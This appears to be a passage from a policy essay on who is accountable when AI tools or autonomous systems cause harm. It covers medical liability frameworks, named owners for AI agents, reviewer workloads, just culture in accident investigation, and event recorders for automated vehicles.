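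The FSMB is less fair in what it expects doctors to know. Even when an algorithm is too complex for people to understand, the FSMB expects doctors to give a "reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its recommendation. A doctor can usually explain why a recommendation suits a patient, but may be able to do little more than guess how an opaque program arrived at it.

The policy also asks hospitals to train doctors on their AI tools, give them reports on how well each tool performs, and review the tools regularly. A doctor would need all of this to take responsibility for decisions made with the tools. But medical boards regulate doctors, not technology, so they can discipline a radiologist for ignoring a tool's error rate but can't discipline a hospital for never providing it. This is partly why the doctor is "ultimately" responsible.

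This arrangement does not work when no doctor is involved. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a group to study AI tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a physician (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In December it called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). The recommendations will have an effect only where state boards adopt them.

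### How contracts move the cost

Doctors' organisations want to share the liability. In the autumn of 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The AMA presents it as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation. The framework is also in the interest of the AMA's members, and Bettelheim (2026) headlined the story *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Doctors are divided on sharing liability. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

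In its framework, the AMA also objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In such a clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the software company 40 per cent at fault. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the company for claims that arise from clinical use, and a court enforces the clause, the hospital also pays the company's $400,000, even though the jury's division of fault is unchanged.

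A clause can instead require the vendor to cover the hospital for defects in the software. Which version a hospital gets depends on its bargaining power and on whether its lawyers notice the clause. The doctor who signs the reports usually has no part in the negotiation. The contract cannot take away the patient's right to sue the doctor, and it may not protect doctors unless it mentions them.

Under the AMA's approach, physicians who use a tool as intended should be protected, according to *AMA Outlines Shared Liability for AI-Related Patient Harm* (Pierce, 2026). How much protection this gives depends largely on who defines the intended use. If the vendor's manual requires a physician to verify every result independently, any doctor who misses an error can appear to have misused the tool. The waterworks' supplier relied on similar wording. To protect doctors in practice, a rule would have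 to take into account whether the required check was possible in the time the hospital allowed.

### Employees who answer for an AI's decisions

Many office workers have to answer for decisions that a machine made. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. They found that AI had one of three roles in their participants' work. For the six doctors, it was an assistant, and the doctors made the final decision themselves.

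For the five finance workers, the AI was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and the worker told the customer the decision. One banker said customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer could not explain why one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other did not. Two branch managers mentioned bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had little way to add it.

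Lee and colleagues call this authority-responsibility mismatch an accountability-authority asymmetry. In its everyday form, accountability meant that the banker had to give a disappointed customer reasons that nobody had given the banker, rather than pay damages or lose a licence. The banker needed explanations to pass on to the customer, such as which change in the customer's finances would have led to an approval, so explanations written for the system's user would not be enough.

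In the third role, the AI acted as a manager. It assigned shifts or recommended candidates, and everyone came to be expected to follow its output. A recruiting director said that after the AI makes a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Employees have to explain themselves to the team only when they disagree with the AI. The mock jurors showed the same unevenness, but here it occurs before anything has gone wrong.

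The study is too small to show how common these situations are. Each role also appeared in only one line of work, so some of the differences might be due to banking or medicine rather than the AI's position. But a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology had similar results. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), it found that employees had to justify AI decisions they did not make. Employees who had no continuing chance to learn from the people hearing these explanations often felt pushed to go along with the AI.

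### A named owner for every agent

Many companies are now advised to give every AI agent a named human owner. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that each AI system have a documented owner, "not a committee", who is accountable for its performance and failures. It also recommends that a senior executive take charge of the ethical use of AI, and that teams decide for each task whether a person must approve the AI's decisions or only supervise them.

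There is a good practical case for giving each agent one named owner. When an agent starts sending customers the wrong refunds, someone has to know whom to call. If five managers share an agent, each may assume that another is reading its error reports. A named owner also has a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent goes live. RAND cites a study of clinical decision systems in which people were less likely to rely on the machine uncritically when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Knowing more about AI did not reliably have this effect, and people with moderate knowledge relied on the machine the most.

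But those people could act on their accountability by making a different decision, which an owner who can't change what the agent does is unable to do. Suppose a company buys an agent to pay its suppliers and names an accounts clerk as the owner. The IT department controls the agent's permissions, the finance director chose its payment limit, and the vendor updates the model every month. The clerk can only see a list of completed payments. If the agent pays a fraudster $90,000, the clerk will be the only person named in the company's register.

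The company made that clerk a moral crumple zone deliberately, or at least formally. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, the deletion traces back to the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Calling the agent "autonomous" hides those people's decisions, and naming one junior employee as its owner can hide them just as well.

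Experts agree more about how companies shouldn't govern AI agents than about who should own them. In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked AI experts whether they agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as making decisions autonomously. Of the 29 who responded, 72 per cent agreed or strongly agreed, according to SmarterArticles. Another 17 per cent, including Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, disagreed, and the rest were neutral. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine to treat agents as autonomous when little was at stake.

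The panel rejected the idea that the agent itself is the decision maker, but this leaves open which people should answer for it, so the 72 per cent does not show support for named owners. The organisers then made two recommendations that are in tension: to name an accountable human for every decision, and to govern the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. According to SmarterArticles, a company can name a person much more easily than it can govern a whole system, so it may stop after the first.

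The problem grows when several agents work in sequence. One might choose a supplier, another draft the order and a third pay for it. A paper in the journal *Digital Society*, which SmarterArticles also describes, uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the way moral responsibility diminishes across the steps of such a workflow. The employee who approves the payment assumes that somebody checked the supplier, while the employee who approved the supplier assumed that the payment would be properly checked. Although each agent has an owner, nobody is responsible for confirming that these assumptions are true.

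A company can keep the advantages of having a named person responsible by naming one for each duty, much as a RACI chart does, and choosing people who can carry out that duty. For the payment agent, the finance director would be responsible for the payment limit, the head of IT for the permissions, and whoever signed the vendor contract would be responsible for the vendor's updates. One of them would also be responsible for how the agents work together. The clerk could still be the person to call at six in the evening, provided that the clerk can stop the agent and is responsible only for deciding whether to stop it.

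### Sixty approvals an hour

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's work without calculating how long the checks take. Suppose the payment agent prepares 420 payments a day and one employee has seven hours to approve them, which leaves one minute for each. A proper check takes four minutes, because the employee has to open the invoice, compare it with the order and the delivery note, and confirm the supplier's bank details.

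420 payments × 4 minutes = 1,680 minutes = 28 hours

The company needs four reviewers and has one. That person can check 105 payments a day properly and must either approve the other 315 unchecked or skip most of the steps on all 420. If 2 per cent of the payments are wrong, that is about eight a day. A reviewer who picked 105 at random and caught every error among them would stop about two of the eight and approve about six, which the company's records would show as approved by a human.

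Refusing also takes time. If the reviewer spends ten minutes writing to the supplier and recording the reason, one refusal uses up the time for ten approvals. Handling all eight errors this way would take 80 minutes, almost a fifth of the day. The most careful reviewer would therefore have the longest backlog, and a manager who looked only at the number of payments processed would rate that reviewer the worst on the team.

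More reviewers would solve the problem but might cost more than the agent saves. A cheaper option is to check fewer payments. If 80 of the 420 are large or go to a new bank account, checking them properly takes five hours and 20 minutes, which leaves 100 minutes for refusals and a few spot checks. The remaining payments go out without human approval, and the log marks them as unreviewed. The finance director, who decided which payments need a check, is responsible for the unreviewed ones.

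Some errors will still get through, possibly more than with four reviewers. But the reviewer is now accountable only for payments they had time to examine. The director can also see what the policy costs and change it, whereas with 420 signatures a day, it would have seemed that nothing needed to change.

### What it takes to say no

Thomas Davenport, who studies how companies use technology, discussed this subject in a video *MIT Sloan Management Review* released in June 2026. Shimabukuro's (2026) transcript puts Davenport's remarks under the heading "Human oversight is becoming performative". London Business School's *Who's in charge?* describes meaningful oversight as giving people the time, authority and understanding to stop the AI when necessary. EU law will require something similar of organisations that use high-risk AI systems.

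Authority to stop the AI is of little use once the AI has acted. In many organisations people become involved only when a price looks wrong or a customer complains, as an article in Stuff (2026) points out. They can then repair the damage, but calling that approval is misleading. For a decision that is hard to reverse, the agent has to wait for an answer and treat silence as a no. If a payment goes out automatically after 15 minutes, a reviewer who was away is treated as having approved it without seeing it.

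The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come only from the AI. An agent's summary of an invoice may repeat the agent's mistake, so the reviewer should see the invoice itself. It also helps the reviewer to know when the AI is likely to be wrong. One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that an AI looking for bleeds should warn when the quality of a scan might limit its performance, or when a scan doesn't match the AI's training data. Such a warning would help the radiologist decide where to spend extra time, which a general confidence score may not.

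Competence is harder to supply because approving an AI's work may not teach people to do that work themselves. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans unaided can recognise a doubtful alert, but a trainee who has always seen the AI's answer first may not develop that skill. One doctor in the same study found the tools too opaque to learn from during training, and learned to use them only after developing independent judgement in other ways. Employers who want competent reviewers in ten years will have to let some people do the work without the machine, even though this is slower.

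Reviewers also need protection when they refuse to sign off. Managers can't excuse every refusal, because an employee who rejected every payment would bring the company to a halt, but they can judge refusals and approvals by the same standard. If a reviewer had good grounds to stop a payment that turns out to be genuine, the delay should count against them no more than a reasonable approval that turns out badly. Asking for reasons only when someone disagrees with the AI breaks this rule. The company could instead ask for reasons for every refusal and a random sample of approvals.

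A company can test whether its approval step works by occasionally adding a payment it knows is wrong, with a safeguard that stops the money from being sent. It can learn very little from the refusal rate alone, because a reviewer who never refuses a payment may have an excellent AI agent or may not be checking. If reviewers miss seven out of ten planted errors, the company should first examine their workload and the information they see on screen. Using the results to discipline individuals would encourage reviewers to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

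The most important thing for a reviewer to refuse may be the terms of the job. A reviewer who calculates that a target of 60 approvals an hour leaves no time to check anything can tell the manager so. If the manager keeps the target, the manager has decided to send out unchecked payments, and the approvals should be recorded under the manager's name.

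## Investigating accidents and assigning fault afterwards

After an accident, investigators compare the roles people had on paper with what they were actually doing, and the two often differ. At Überlingen, the documents conflicted about who commanded the Tupolev, and managers had long let one of the two night controllers leave to rest. Investigators who relied only on paper roles would blame people for duties their managers had let lapse. Without those roles, though, they would struggle to tell neglect from bad luck.

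### Keeping blame out of the investigation

ICAO's rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. According to the wording reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), prevention is the "sole objective" of an investigation, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings to apportion blame to be separate from the investigation, because investigators need people to talk. A pilot who expects to be prosecuted will say very little, and a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit will let its lawyers answer the questions.

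The U.S. Code bars every part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report from civil actions for damages. But eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* (1998) separates the board's own report, which contains the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which litigants can use. The distinction can be hard to apply. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge threw out a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration based on it.

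The statute gives an operator only limited protection. In a civil trial over the Uber crash, jurors could not have read that the board put Rafaela Vasquez's inattention first among the causes, but they could have read the investigators' factual findings about where she was looking. The statute also mentions only civil damages, and Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates similar investigators for self-driving cars. Section 60 requires the minister to appoint at least one inspector, who must be a civil servant. Under section 61, the inspectors' main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks from these cars, and "it is no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". They will have nothing to investigate until the government authorises a car.

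Inspectors will be able to require anyone to provide information, order people not to alter evidence, and search premises, normally with a warrant. If the police are also investigating, an inspector can insist on interviewing a suspect first. Anyone who refuses to cooperate without a reasonable excuse, or who knowingly gives a misleading answer, can go to prison for up to two years.

An inspector's report may include findings that let readers infer blame, as long as it expresses no opinion on blame. It could presumably include "The user did not respond for 14 seconds", for example. The Act does not settle whether courts may admit these reports, or the information behind them, and leaves that to later regulations. A user-in-charge might therefore have to explain to an inspector why they missed a transition demand, then face the same question from the police. Human rights law would probably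 limit the use of forced answers at a trial, but the regulations should explicitly ban it, because otherwise lawyers will advise users to tell inspectors as little as possible.

### Just culture

An employer still has to decide whether to discipline the operator. A *just culture* is a policy of distinguishing honest error from reckless conduct in that decision. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) treated it as part of a safety culture that managers can deliberately build. He thought most effective remedies for human error were the job of technical managers and regulators, because those remedies concern the conditions people work under.

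The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) made just culture part of aviation law. It defines this as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report significant safety risks within 72 hours, and their employers may not penalise them on the basis of a report. This protection covers ordinary carelessness, but not wilful misconduct or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. A European Commission review found that the regulation had led to more and better reports, but that the just culture provisions were difficult to implement.

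The regulation restricts how reports can be used against people but does not give them general immunity for the error, a weakness that will grow with automation. Governments, for example, must refrain from proceedings over an inadvertent breach only if they learned of it solely through a report, and national criminal law can override even that. If an employer already knows from a log that a controller missed an alert, the controller's own report adds little information and gives the controller little protection.

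### A missed alert at a port

Reason proposed a series of questions for deciding whether someone is to blame for an error. The first are whether the person meant to cause harm and whether alcohol or drugs played a part. Vietnam Airlines sets out the later ones in a guide. The best known is the *substitution test*: could another person, equally motivated, competent and qualified, have made the same error in similar circumstances?

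In a hypothetical case, an operator at a port supervises six driverless trucks from a control room at night. At the start of the shift, the operator mutes the alert sound, against the written procedure. At 3:12 a truck stops in front of something it cannot identify and sends an alert. If nobody responds within 20 seconds, the truck moves on slowly. The operator is helping another truck and misses the alert, so the first truck moves on and breaks a mechanic's leg.

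1. *Did the operator intend harm?* No.
2. *Were alcohol or drugs involved?* No.
3. *Did the operator knowingly break a rule?* Yes, by muting the sound. The guide then asks whether the system encouraged the violation, or whether it had become normal local practice. The sound went off about 90 times a night, nearly always for puddles. Everyone on nights muted it, including the supervisor.
4. *Could the operator have foreseen the danger?* Reason's foresight test asks whether the person was knowingly doing something that an average operator would recognise as making a serious error more likely. Muting an alarm probably qualifies, so this answer counts against the operator.
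5. *Would a substitute have done better?* The port plays a recording of the screen to ten operators from another terminal. They have the same training, the sound is off, they must help the second truck, and they have not heard about the injury. Seven miss the alert.
6. *Has the operator made similar errors before?* Yes, twice that spring. The guide treats this as a possible reason for more training or counselling, not as evidence of guilt.

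The port should not punish the operator for missing the alert. If nine of the ten substitutes had caught it, the port would next have asked whether poor training or selection explained the difference, and considered negligence if neither did. The muting is harder to judge. Disciplining one person for what the whole shift did would be arbitrary, so the port should fix the false alarms first, then enforce the rule on everyone.

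The test sets no threshold for how many substitutes must make the same mistake before the operator is excused. Almost anyone could miss an alert, and the port would not know what to conclude if three substitutes out of ten did. The test also excuses bad habits once they are common enough. But it can be applied to managers as well as operators. The port could ask whether another competent manager, knowing that the sound was off, would have let a truck move without a response from the operator. If not, the manager has more to explain than the operator does.

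### Who draws the line

The result at the port depended on who asked the questions. Sidney Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objects that proposals of this kind look for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, as though culpability were a fixed property of the act. He thinks people construct culpability through the language they use to describe an incident, so the main question is who gets to draw the line. A prosecutor might call the muting "disabling a safety device", while the night shift would call it turning off a noise that was nearly always a false alarm, and both descriptions are accurate. Courts can disagree in the same way, as they did about the two controllers in the Japanese near-collision.

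Dekker's *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* sets out a good case for still having a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Without one, staff have little reason to be careful or to report mistakes, and the public needs protection from dangerous people. His argument shows that where to draw the line is a judgement, and a panel that has watched the screen recording can make a better-informed one than a prosecutor with a one-page incident form.

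His point is most useful for choosing the panel before an accident. The manager who approved the 20-second rule should not sit on it. The panel should include operators, who know what a normal night is like, but preferably from another site, since close colleagues may protect one another.

The mechanic may be dissatisfied, because the safety investigators do not assign blame, the port has excused the operator, and the manager still has a job. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety site, a specialist in just culture acknowledged that what is just to one person can seem deeply unjust to another. The complaint that nobody answers for the accident is strong whenever the process stops at excusing the operator. Anyone who excuses the operator because of how the system worked is making a claim about the system, and the people who controlled it should then have to respond.

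Dekker's *Just Culture* distinguishes retributive accountability, in which someone is punished for breaking a rule, from restorative accountability, which starts from who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. The mechanic might want lost wages, an explanation from the manager in person, and proof that the trucks now stay where they are until someone answers. Some victims would accept that, and others would still want a punishment. A company that prefers the restorative kind also invites fair suspicion, because an apology costs less than a conviction. Victims do not have to rely on the company's goodwill for money, though, since the EU regulation leaves their right to sue to national law.

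### What the records have to show

The port could run the substitution test only because it had recorded the operator's screen. Without the recording, it would have known only that the truck sent an alert at 3:12:00, that nobody answered, and that the truck moved at 3:12:20, which would have looked like 20 seconds of neglect. The recording shows that a network delay kept the alert off the screen until 3:12:08, when it appeared beneath two older ones, leaving the operator 12 seconds to respond.

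Investigators need to know whether the person or the machine had control, what the machine showed the person, and how long the person had to respond. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs when the lane-keeping system turns on or off and whether the driver overrode it by steering, braking or accelerating. It also logs each transition demand (a request for the driver to take over) and its cause, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. A driver cannot turn on the lane-keeping system unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the car must ask the driver to take over.

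The recorder's data establish fairly well who had control, and usually how long the driver had to take over. The timestamps are in whole seconds and may be off by one second, which seldom matters when the driver has ten seconds to respond. It would matter in a crash like Uber's, where the alert and the operator's response both came in the last second before impact. The recorder must preserve the order of such events, but not the fractions of a second between them.

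The log shows that the system issued a demand, but investigators have to infer that the driver could see and hear it. The regulation requires a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, and the warning must become stronger within four seconds.

The broader UN regulation expected in early 2027 would give investigators more evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a working group agreed in April to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a collision, to seven seconds after it. A UN forum approved the regulation in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries until late January to object.

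Seven seconds of images may be too short for disputes about a handover. The British commuter in the earlier example had from 8:40:00 to 8:40:10 to take over. If a lorry had hit the stopped car at 8:40:20, the images would begin at 8:40:13, so they would show the collision but not the ten seconds that determine whether the commuter keeps the immunity. A court would still depend on the event log for those ten seconds.

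Someone also has to copy the log in time, because new entries replace the oldest once the memory is full. A note to Regulation 157 equates 2,500 entries with about six months of use, but Vasquez's case took more than five years to reach a guilty plea. The British inspectors' power to forbid people to alter evidence could help preserve the log if they use it within days.

### Who holds the evidence

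Regulation 157 leaves access to the data to national law. The carmakers' association OICA complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that there were no common rules for providing or retrieving the data, and that some countries wanted extra items such as the car's location. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long they keep it, according to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. That helps officials more than it helps a driver who has to prove that no valid takeover demand had expired.

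Office AI has no equivalent of this recorder. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), point out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Company logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model's version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved, and the settings and thresholds used. Several suppliers may each hold part of this information. The system may also behave differently a few months after the company tested it.

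Suppose a lender refuses a loan in May and the applicant challenges the refusal in November. The lender's only records are the application and the word "declined". Since May, its software supplier has changed the threshold and the model's provider has replaced the model. The lender is legally required to explain the decision but can no longer reproduce it. The loan officer who told the applicant has even less information. A lender can prevent this only in advance, by storing the version and settings with every decision and by contractually requiring its suppliers to keep everything else needed to reproduce the decision until the customer can no longer bring a claim.

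Investigators need a record of who decided how the machines would operate, as well as of what the operator did. The port's log would show the muted alarm beside the operator's login, but not who chose to let the trucks move after 20 seconds. The port could fix this by logging every change to the trucks' settings with the name of the person who approved it.
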